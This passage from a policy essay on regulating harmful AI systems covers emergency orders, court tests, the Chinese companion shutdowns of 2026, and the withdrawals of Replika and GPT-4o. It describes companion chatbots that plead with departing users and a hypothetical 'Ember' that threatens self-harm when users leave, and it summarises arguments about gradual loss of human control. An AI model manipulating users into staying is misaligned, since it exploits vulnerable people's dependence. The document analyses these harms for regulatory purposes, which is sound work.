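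The danger of political misuse is harder to remove. When the order came, Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the order partly to personality clashes between the company and the administration. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves a political motive, but without published criteria Anthropic could not show that officials had treated it differently from its rivals.

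Such an order can also lead companies that never receive one to accept conditions that no law imposes and no court has reviewed. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models and expressly avoided mandatory licensing. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

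A power to stop manipulation may be even easier to misuse than one based on national security, because governments and their critics often disagree about what counts as manipulation. An official could describe a chatbot's criticism of the government as covert influence and switch the chatbot off during an election. This would be harder if the law allowed emergency orders only for specific conduct, such as obstructing users who try to leave, because the official would need transcripts of that conduct.

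## Choosing a measure and defending it in court

An order against one specific kind of conduct is easier to defend in court than a broad one. Judges in the EU and the United States apply different tests, but under all of them an authority is more likely to succeed if it can name the harm, tie it to a feature of the system and explain why a milder measure would not work.

### Six steps to a measure

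1. Name the route of harm: manipulation, induced dependence or a displaced decision.
2. Find the feature that causes it, such as a message, a ranking rule or an automatic freeze on payments.
3. Ask whether removing that feature would be enough.
4. Check who has the power to order the change, and under which law.
5. Compare the cost of waiting for better evidence with the cost of a wrongful order.
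6. Set the conditions for lifting the order before issuing it.

Starting with the harm keeps an authority from choosing whatever measure its powers happen to allow. Italy's Garante, for example, had powers over data, so its conditions for Replika's return did not address adults' attachment to the chatbot.

A rough calculation helps with the comparison of costs. Suppose a companion chatbot has 200,000 adult users, and an audit suggests that its pleas delay 5,000 cancellations a month, at $20 each. If that is right, the pleas do harm of *H* = $100,000 a month. An order also has a monthly cost, *C*, whether or not the suspicion is right. If *p* is the probability that it is right, acting now beats waiting when:

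*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

An order to remove the pleas might cost $5,000 a month in engineering and testing, so it is worth making if the authority's suspicion has more than a 5% chance of being right. Suspending the chatbot would deprive 200,000 people of a service worth perhaps $10 a month to each, or $2 million in total. That is 20 times the $100,000 monthly harm from the pleas, so suspension would be a mistake even if the authority were certain of the harm. If the authority suspected harm that it valued at $4 million a month, and no smaller change would stop it, suspension would make sense once the chance of the suspicion being right exceeded 50%.

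A death or a lost friendship can't be valued well in money. The calculation also shows only whether a measure is worth ordering, not whether the law allows it. But to do the calculation, the authority has to state its assumptions, which the company can then challenge.

The table applies the steps to three invented systems.

| | Companion for adults | Shopping agent that steers buyers | Benefits-scoring tool |
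|---|---|---|---|
| Route of harm | Induced dependence, with manipulation when users try to leave | Manipulation | Displaced decision |
| Feature | Pleas after a goodbye or a request to delete the account | A hidden rule that favours products paying the provider a commission | An automatic freeze above a set score, which officers cannot lift |
| Is removing it enough? | Yes for leaving, but constant agreement may still create dependence | Yes, if the agent then ranks by what the buyer asked for | No, if officers have no time to question the score |
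| Who has the power? | Consumer authorities in the EU, attorneys general in US states, the internet regulator in China | Consumer authorities in the EU, the FTC or attorneys general in the US | The benefits office itself, or a data-protection authority in the EU |
| Cost of waiting | More unwanted use, and perhaps grave harm to a few people | Small overpayments by many buyers, mostly refundable | Missed rent and meals, which a later payment cannot undo |
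| Cost of a wrongful order | Low, because the companion stays available | Lost commission for the provider | Some payments to fraudsters, partly recoverable |
| Measure | The session must end when the user asks to leave | No hidden commission in the ranking | No freeze without an officer's decision, and fewer files per officer |
| Condition for lifting the order | No pleas, in any wording, in 300 test goodbyes | The same ranking with commissions switched on and off | Officers catch most planted errors and release payments when they should |

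If no pleas appeared in 300 tests, a rate above 1% would be unlikely. Lifting the order ends the special supervision but not the underlying legal duty, so the company still could not bring back the pleas.

None of the three systems needs to leave the market. Withdrawal becomes reasonable if the company refuses to remove the feature or keeps bringing it back in new forms, or if the harm comes from the product as a whole. The case for fast action is strongest for the benefits tool, because its harm is the hardest to reverse and the office can end the freezes without waiting for a regulator.

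### Proportionality and the right to be heard in EU law

EU courts consider a measure proportionate if it is suitable for a legitimate aim, no less restrictive measure would achieve that aim equally well, and its disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim. Suspending the companion in the table would probably fail the second condition, because an order to stop the pleas would give users who want to leave the same protection. An authority that chooses suspension should record which milder measures it considered and why they would fail, for example because two earlier updates did not work.

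An authority does not have to wait for complete proof. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it made bacteria resistant to human medicines. But the court held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. An audit that finds pleas and a trial that shows their effect would establish much more than a hypothetical risk, while a worry that warm voices might weaken friendships in twenty years probably would not. The comparison has limits, because EU legislators adopted that ban and courts give them more discretion than a national authority acting against one company.

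The right to be heard lets a company learn the main evidence against it and reply before the authority decides. The EU's market surveillance rules let an authority act first in urgent cases, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly. In a 2013 case about the detention of migrants, the Court of Justice held that a failure to hear someone invalidates a decision only if the outcome might otherwise have been different. Authorities cannot rely much on this test, because a software company can nearly always say that it would have offered a technical fix that might have changed the outcome.

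### The injunction test in the United States

A US attorney general who wants a chatbot changed before trial needs a preliminary injunction, and a company that wants to block a new law asks for the same kind of order. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court set out four things that the party asking must show in federal court:

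- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardship between the parties favours it
- the injunction is in the public interest.

Perez notes that the Court rejected a "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient a standard. State courts apply similar tests, and a state court will decide Florida's motion against OpenAI. The FTC's own statute sets an easier test for the agency and does not mention irreparable harm.

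Irreparable harm would be the hardest element to prove in the case of the student whose companion pleads with him to keep his account, because the company could refund his $60. An authority would do better to present evidence of harm that money cannot repair, such as self-harm or months of missed schooling, and link it to the feature it wants removed. General evidence that chatbots can be dangerous would not justify an order about how a companion responds when a user tries to leave.

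The same test can protect a regulator from a company. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nudes took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before that, arguing that the ban violated free speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's finding that the balance of hardship "weighs heavily in favor of the state". xAI has appealed. Because the court based its ruling largely on the delay, the ruling settles little about whether such a ban is constitutional, and a company that sues promptly may do better.

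### How a blanket order failed

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a vast oil spill. The US Department of the Interior then halted deepwater drilling for six months. Drilling-service companies led by Hornbeck Offshore sued, and a federal judge blocked the halt, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" (quoted in Perez). The department had assumed, without assessing the other deepwater rigs, that they were all as dangerous as the one that exploded.

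The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with much the same effect. The new order defined the halt by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, and gave fuller reasons. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium and had not barred the department from imposing another. The second order stayed in force until the department lifted it that October, so no court ruled on whether its reasons were good enough.

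The halt also did economic harm that outlasted it. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An authority that suspended every companion chatbot after one user's suicide would repeat the mistake the department made in its first drilling order, which lacked an individual finding. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz often pressured departing users to stay, while Flourish never did. Suspending only the apps found to pressure departing users would cover PolyBuzz but not Flourish, and the authority could cite the audit as its individual finding. If a court still blocked the order, the authority could issue a narrower one with better evidence, but reissuing the same order would expose it to the same lawsuit.

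### Free-speech scrutiny of chatbot rules

A US company can also argue that a rule on what its chatbot writes violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The result often depends on how strictly the court examines the rule. If the rule applies to speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule only has to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

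Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway said the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and left the point open. She also held that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She allowed Garcia's product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. A regulator can use the same distinction and target how the app works, but other courts need not follow one trial judge's ruling.

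The case law on social media is firmer. Florida's HB 3, signed in 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with a feature such as autoplay video or infinite scroll. Children aged 14 and 15 need a parent's consent to hold accounts on these platforms. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued. Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025, finding that it was likely unconstitutional and that Florida had less burdensome ways to deal with addictive platforms.

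The Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, suspended that injunction in November 2025 by two to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in dissent that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" (MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*). On 14 October 2026 three judges unanimously overturned the injunction. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the law applies regardless of the topics discussed on a platform, so it is as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram (The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026)). The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the court thought the law would probably survive a full challenge because it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The case now returns to the trial court.

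A day later the same court rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law that requires age checks and parental consent for under-16s. NetChoice challenged the entire law but discussed only some of the sites it covered. According to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), a challenger must give the court enough information to weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. This requirement makes a broad statute harder to challenge as a whole, but a company can still contest how an authority applies it to one product.

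These rulings do not bind courts elsewhere. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit withdrew its July opinion in a case about Texas's online-safety law for minors and ordered a rehearing by the full court (*Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026)).

HB 3 is a better model for restricting a chatbot's features than its words. Unprompted notifications and rewards for daily use work much like autoplay, and a legislature can restrict them without regard to the content of any message. But a companion chatbot expresses affection in words, and a ban on guilt-inducing messages depends on their content, so a court might apply the stricter test. Florida's request to limit ChatGPT's use of first-person language has the same problem.

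A rule requiring a chatbot to end the session when a user asks to leave avoids most of this difficulty, because it applies regardless of what the chatbot would have said next. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), similarly recommends regulating design features instead of content. It would prohibit features that make it harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay, for both adults and children. The commission warns that users' right to receive a chatbot's output might still limit such rules. No court appears to have tested one.

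### Federal pre-emption of state AI law

A rule that passes the free-speech test can still fail if federal law overrides it, which lawyers call pre-emption. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any statute that generally pre-empts state AI law. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration relies on lawsuits and on conditions for federal broadband grants. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to bring the lawsuits. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, its first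 attempt to have a court invalidate a state AI law.

Colorado replaced that law in May with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The lawsuit added to pressure from industry, which had been asking for changes since 2024. The new law still offers some protection against displaced decisions in fields such as lending, health care and government services. Companies must tell people within 30 days what part an automated system played in a decision against them, and people can ask for human review. But companies have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which an employer with 10,000 applicants will probably interpret in its own favour.

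Members of Congress have also proposed pre-empting state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the blocked laws as those on AI development, so rules on how a finished chatbot treats its users might have survived. The SAFE BOTs Act, another House bill, threatens such rules more directly. It would require notices and three-hour break reminders for minors and stop states from passing laws on the same matters, so a weak national rule could displace stronger state ones.

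The executive order has influenced state legislatures without overriding any of their laws. States enacted 16 chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, but JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because the order makes an exception for child safety. This leaves adults such as the 22-year-old student with less protection. A state attorney general's safest basis for a case on their behalf is probably the general law on unfair practices, which the campaign against AI-specific statutes does not directly threaten.

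### Harm from many lawful systems

An order against a single product cannot deal with a loss of agency caused by the combined use of many lawful ones. Suppose every benefits office in a country adopts scoring software that meets all the conditions in the table. Officers can overrule it, and at first they do. But the software is usually right, so the offices gradually stop training people to assess claims without it. Fifteen years later, officers still have the power to overrule the score but can no longer tell when they should. No office has broken a rule, and an order against one office would only make it slower than the others.

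*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could undermine human agency across whole societies. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do these things more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI system malfunctions or seizes power. Economic and political changes can reinforce each other, for example when companies that profit from automation lobby for laws that favour more of it. Competition makes the process hard to stop, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. The paper argues that the loss could become permanent.

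Critics can reply that people would use AI to defend themselves. An assistant that served its user's interests could explain a refusal of benefits and draft an appeal in minutes, which most claimants cannot do today. This would help individuals a lot, but it would not solve the problem of competition, because employers and governments would have capable assistants too.

People could keep control as owners and voters even if few of them worked, as retired people do now, but this would depend on governments that enforce property rights and count votes. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens' consent, which is already a problem in some oil-rich states.

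The argument is also a forecast, and nobody has shown that today's many small delegations add up to a loss of control. People have handed tasks to machines for centuries and often gained freedom as a result. That is a good reason not to restrict useful products because of this theory alone, but it does not justify waiting for proof if the loss would be irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain over economic, cultural and political life. They also discuss requiring human decisions in important areas, using taxes on AI-generated revenue to support people's participation, and making democratic institutions faster and more representative. Most of this is work for legislatures. A country that acted alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided.

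Regulators could start with measurement. For example, a data-protection authority inspecting a benefits office could record how often officers overrule the software and how many of them can still decide a claim without it. If it published those figures for every office each year, a legislature could see officers losing that skill while there were still people able to teach it.

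## Shutting down a system that people depend on

The more a chatbot has made people depend on it, the more its sudden removal can hurt them. If an authority orders a companion chatbot off the market, someone who talks to it for five hours a day may lose their main source of comfort, while an occasional user will hardly notice. The company can use the authority's own evidence of dependence to argue against the shutdown. Practical dependence causes similar problems. A benefits office that has relied on scoring software for years may be unable to process claims on the day the software is withdrawn.

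### The Chinese shutdowns of July 2026

China's rules on companion services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the country's biggest AI apps removed their user-built characters at about the same time. Users had given these chatbots names, personalities and voices, and had often modelled them on a celebrity, a former partner or a dead relative. The companies called them "agents", but they kept a separate line of AI agents that carry out tasks, as Maynard points out in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.

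Tencent removed the feature from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that their characters would stop working on 15 July, citing "product function adjustments", according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). The next day, Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable human-like and user-built characters on 10 July. Just Security reports ten days' notice, but by these dates Doubao's users had 12 days and Qwen's had six.

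In March 2026 Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million. Those figures cover all users, and neither company has published how many had a companion. The latest indirect evidence is from 2024, when ByteDance said users had built more than 8 million characters on Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users (The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*).

Doubao let users read their old conversations until 15 October, while Qwen's users lost theirs at the shutdown. Doubao suggested taking screenshots or exporting text, but had no button to export everything. In *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时*, 刘, 任 and 陈 (2026) reported for China's Economic Observer that one woman would have had to select tens of thousands of messages by hand.

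ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. They could move some data there but not their characters' memory of past conversations. One user found that the app stopped after 15 to 20 minutes because her "energy" had run out. To continue, she could wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month (just under $4). Maoxiang's age checks were also weak. According to Just Security, the app's privacy policy said only that the platform "may" verify ages.

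Many users grieved. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who had talked to her character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a copy of her former boyfriend. She had become addicted, which kept her clinging to the past, yet she joined a campaign for users' rights, paid for a replacement on another platform and said she would pay Doubao to bring the original back. The shutdown seems to have taken something useful from Li and ended something harmful for Chen, but it distressed them both.

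*‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that some users deleted the apps in protest or urged others to call the authorities. Some parents of young children were relieved.

### Removal instead of redesign

China's rules did not require the platforms to remove every adult's companion. A company could have tried to comply by adding better age checks, break reminders and characters that let people leave. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told 刘 and colleagues that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business.

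Doubao and Qwen chose removal because it was the least costly way to avoid risk, according to a ByteDance employee. The employee said the company could not check so many user-built characters to the standard the rules demanded. The platforms also removed language tutors, a kind of service the rules normally exempt, because some users had started romances with them.

*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that regulators had not yet published detailed standards. Users proposed checking real names or charging for access instead of ending the features, though charging would have done nothing about dependence.

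The uncertainty explains the removal better than it explains the short notice. Regulators had issued the rules on 10 April, 96 days before they took effect, but ByteDance didn't tell users until 12 days before that date. It may have spent the intervening 84 days deciding whether it could comply. A regulator that sets a firm deadline should also set a minimum notice period, because a company has little reason to announce bad news early.

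### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, after the Italian order, Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play worldwide without notice to users. About half of them had a romantic relationship with their companion. The companions now answered their advances with "let's change the subject", and users did not know why or for how long. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

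*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. Part of the increase came from people posting four times as much, but the negative share also rose, from about a quarter to 38%. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63. The researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects and found that only 34 explicitly described such struggles, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

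OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows that people can become attached to a general-purpose model too. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it for paying subscribers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts on X. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described practical dependence, for example in creative work. Users also objected to losing their choice of model, which Lai argues turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The sample covers only English-speaking users who joined the protest, so the findings may not apply to other users.

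The final withdrawal was more orderly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day (The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026)). But 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people, and those who stayed were probably among the most attached. OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model had contributed to suicides and mental-health crises (OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026)). Software developers could still use GPT-4o after February, so another company could build a companion on it.

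| Change | Notice | What users lost | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Erotic role-play | Yes, after about seven weeks, for earlier users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Almost none | The model | Yes, within days, for paying subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | The model in ChatGPT | No |
| Qwen, July 2026 | 6 days | Characters and conversations | Apparently not |
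| Doubao, July 2026 | 12 days | Characters, then conversations three months later | Apparently not |

### Research on the loss of an AI companion

The broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. Companies made half of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons, so regulators can expect to cause more of them. The researchers could measure the reaction to 19 of the cases, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language and compared the results with three unrelated forums to account for wider trends.

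In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the plausible range runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 100 of every 10,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 111. That is a small change for a forum, but it could matter a great deal to the people who wrote the extra posts.

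How a company handled the change also mattered. In 22 of the 30 cases, the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. The immediate rise in the odds of lonely language was 49% larger when users had no such help than when they did. The range is wide, from 7% to 108%, because the analysis included only 19 cases. Do and colleagues also mostly selected changes that had provoked complaints, and they measured what people wrote on Reddit, not their clinical condition. Their results justify a cheap precaution like an export button, but regulators can't use them to predict how many people a particular shutdown will harm.

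In this analysis, advance notice had no clear immediate effect, but signs of depression grew faster afterwards when companies had explained too little beforehand. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Do and colleagues also describe a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed with about a week's notice. Many called the loss a death and tried to rebuild their companion elsewhere.

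Researchers disagree about whether users should be able to restore an earlier version. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 people who used AI companions imagined an update. Among those who imagined their companion turning cold, expected mourning averaged 51 points out of 100, but only 39 if they could restore the old version. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a close reading of about 800 Reddit posts, found that people who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, perhaps because they were already prepared to leave.

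Both findings can be true, because a real option to return removes much of the loss, while false hope of return prolongs it. A company should give the date if a feature is coming back, and say so from the start if it isn't. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have made the second removal harder to accept, since users had learned that protest could work.

### Existing duties to notify users

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* observes that companies face few expectations or requirements to wind down an AI companion carefully. Some general duties apply, the most useful of which are in EU consumer law. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company that makes a digital service noticeably worse for consumers must tell them reasonably in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. Consumers can then usually cancel free of charge within 30 days and recover what they paid for the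 remaining period. But the directive sets no fixed notice period, and it largely leaves the closure of a whole service to contracts and national law.

The GDPR lets users request a copy of their personal data and move the data they provided to another service. The company normally has a month to respond, which is longer than the notice Doubao or Qwen gave. The right to move data applies more clearly to what users typed than to the chatbot's answers, so a company might hand over only the user's side of each conversation.

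The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers when they withdraw or disable a system. It does not require them to inform people who use the system privately. But under EU product-safety law, a company that recalls a physical product, such as a talking toy, must directly notify every affected customer it can identify.

China's rules on companion services don't give users a right to take their data with them, according to The Next Web, although the country's general law on personal information lets people request a copy. In the United States, any notice users get of a shutdown depends mainly on the company's own terms and general consumer law. An authority that orders a withdrawal should therefore require the company, in the order, to notify users, let them export their data and provide support.

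### A wind-down plan

The right notice period depends on how much harm the system does in the meantime. Suppose a companion gravely harms 10 users a week. A sudden shutdown would gravely harm 100 people and an orderly one only 40, so an orderly ending spares 60. The longest notice period worth giving is then:

60 ÷ 10 = 6 weeks

If the company can remove the worst feature on the first day and cut the weekly harm to 5, the limit rises to 12 weeks. If the chatbot harms 60 people a week and no quick repair is possible, the limit is one week. An authority will rarely know these numbers well. A longer notice period also probably spares more people than a short one, up to a point. But the calculation shows why the company should stop the dangerous conduct before it shuts down the service.

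Take Ember, the hypothetical companion that threatens to harm itself when users leave. If its maker can remove the threats at once but the product still has to go, an eight-week plan might look like this:

| Time | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Removes the threats and unprompted messages, closes sign-ups and stops charging |
| Day 1 | Tells every user the end date and the reason, and opens a one-click export |
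| Week 1 | Has trained staff contact users whose recent messages suggest a crisis |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | Lowers the daily limit from two hours to one hour, then to 30 minutes |
| End of week 8 | Ends all conversations on the announced date |
| Next three months | Keeps the archive readable and the support line open |
| Afterwards | Deletes the data, once the authority has secured its evidence |

The export should include both sides of every conversation and the character's settings. Some people will use it to rebuild the companion elsewhere, which may prolong their dependence. But withholding users' own conversations would be a harsh way to prevent this, and many would try to rebuild the character from screenshots anyway.

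No published trial appears to have tested whether a gradual reduction hurts users less than a sudden stop. Character.AI phased in its limit on teenagers' chats, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users called the change "absolute hell". The falling limit in the plan is therefore a guess, and the company should let people leave sooner if they prefer. An authority could test the limit by lowering it for a random half of users and comparing how the two groups feel a month after the service ends.

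Most alerts from a distress detector would be false, so the company should offer the support line to everyone and have a person read the flagged messages before staff contact anyone. Children and their parents each need a separate message. The authority should also warn local crisis services before the announcement so that they can add staff, rather than leave the job to forum moderators.

A farewell from the companion might help some people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed screens in which the chatbot explains that the relationship has an end and that the user keeps what they learned from it. These designs are untested proposals. A farewell in the character's voice could also become another plea, so the authority should approve the wording and users should be able to skip it.

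The company must not send users to an equivalent product of its own, as ByteDance did with Maoxiang. It can tell them about human support and offer a redesigned version that the authority has checked. If such a version is ready before the shutdown, the authority should ask whether withdrawal is still necessary.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives a company at most 15 working days to act, so an eight-week plan does not fit easily. An authority could probably require Ember's threats to stop within the deadline and set out the remaining steps in its own measure, but no court has ruled on this. If the company cannot stop a serious danger, the conversations should end at once, and only the archive, the export and the support line should continue.

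### Whether a wind-down rewards the company

Critics can object that such a plan rewards companies for making people dependent. An authority could take one day to close a product that nobody would miss, but would give a company another two months if its users could not cope without the product. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o only for paying subscribers suggests that users' attachment can also be profitable.

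The objection is strong if the company keeps earning during the wind-down. With 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, two more months would bring in $4 million. Under the plan above, the company would earn nothing and would also have to pay for the servers, the export and the support staff. These costs would rise with users' dependence, which gives companies a reason to avoid creating it.

A company might still hope that protests will save the product. The authority can discourage this by fixing the end date and reopening the decision only for new evidence or a safer design. It should hear users before it orders a withdrawal, because some of them may benefit from the product in ways an audit cannot show. Users' distress at losing the product is a reason to withdraw it carefully, but does not prove that it was good for them.

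The plan works less well if the company has no money. Embodied, which made the children's companion robot Moxie, shut down after a funding round collapsed. It released software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions, but a bankrupt company can't pay staff to answer a support line for three months. Regulators could require large companion services to set aside money for their own closure before they launch, much as EU law makes package-travel companies protect customers' prepayments. This would raise costs for new companies, so the amount should depend on how many people use the service and how heavily.

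## Enforcement when a system has millions of users

A wind-down plan protects users only if somebody can make the company follow it. Perez's finding that most harmful AI systems keep running is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026, the database held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the method and excluded another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, the system kept running or the harm ran its course.

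Something did stop the system in the other 241:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud host cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Agencies and courts together account for 99 stops, or one in 12 of all the incidents. Companies often acted first when an incident embarrassed them publicly. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began posting racist messages.

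Perez also judged whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, stopping the system was possible, but something needed to do it was missing. In 506 of those, what was missing was legal authority rather than technology. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is a typical case. Critics documented its errors and challenged it in court, but US courts went on using it because no institution had the job of suspending it.

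More legal authority would not have solved every problem. In 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm, the missing element was technical. Of those 51, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of these 18 concerned self-harm or bad medical advice.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every incident, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. The models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two coders who nearly always answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. The models also made some of the same mistakes. When Perez re-examined 24 difficult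 cases on which they agreed, five needed changing.

The 80% figure describes the database fairly reliably, and would rise to 86% if the disputed cases were settled the other way. It can't be applied to AI in general because the database omits unreported harms and dangers that were quietly averted. It also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. The 506 figure is much less reliable. It depends on the judgement on which the models' answers differed most, and Perez's rules classed deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through platforms as legal gaps. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is the difficulty of screening such content would call many of those gaps technical.

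### Why governments cancel their own systems

Displaced decisions are better documented, because governments sometimes explain why they abandoned a system. *Automating Public Services*, a Data Justice Lab study by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers asked experts for examples in 2020 and searched news reports and official documents. Of the 61 systems, 32 were used in policing and justice and 12 in welfare administration.

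Agencies cancelled 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on face recognition. Most cancellations had several causes:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigations | 24 |
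| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Doubts about effectiveness came up more than twice as often as official concern about rights. Someone who wants a benefits office to give up its fraud-scoring software may therefore be more likely to succeed by showing that the scores are wrong than by arguing that they weaken officers' judgement. The first argument is unavailable if the scores are accurate, even though accurate scores may displace officers' judgement just as completely.

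Cancellation was often slow. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients false debt notices, ran for about three years, and the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI lasted about six. Redden and colleagues explain why some systems were cancelled. But because few governments publish registers of the systems they use, they could not count the ones that stayed in use, so we can't tell from their study how often bad systems are cancelled.

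### Finding harm in private conversations

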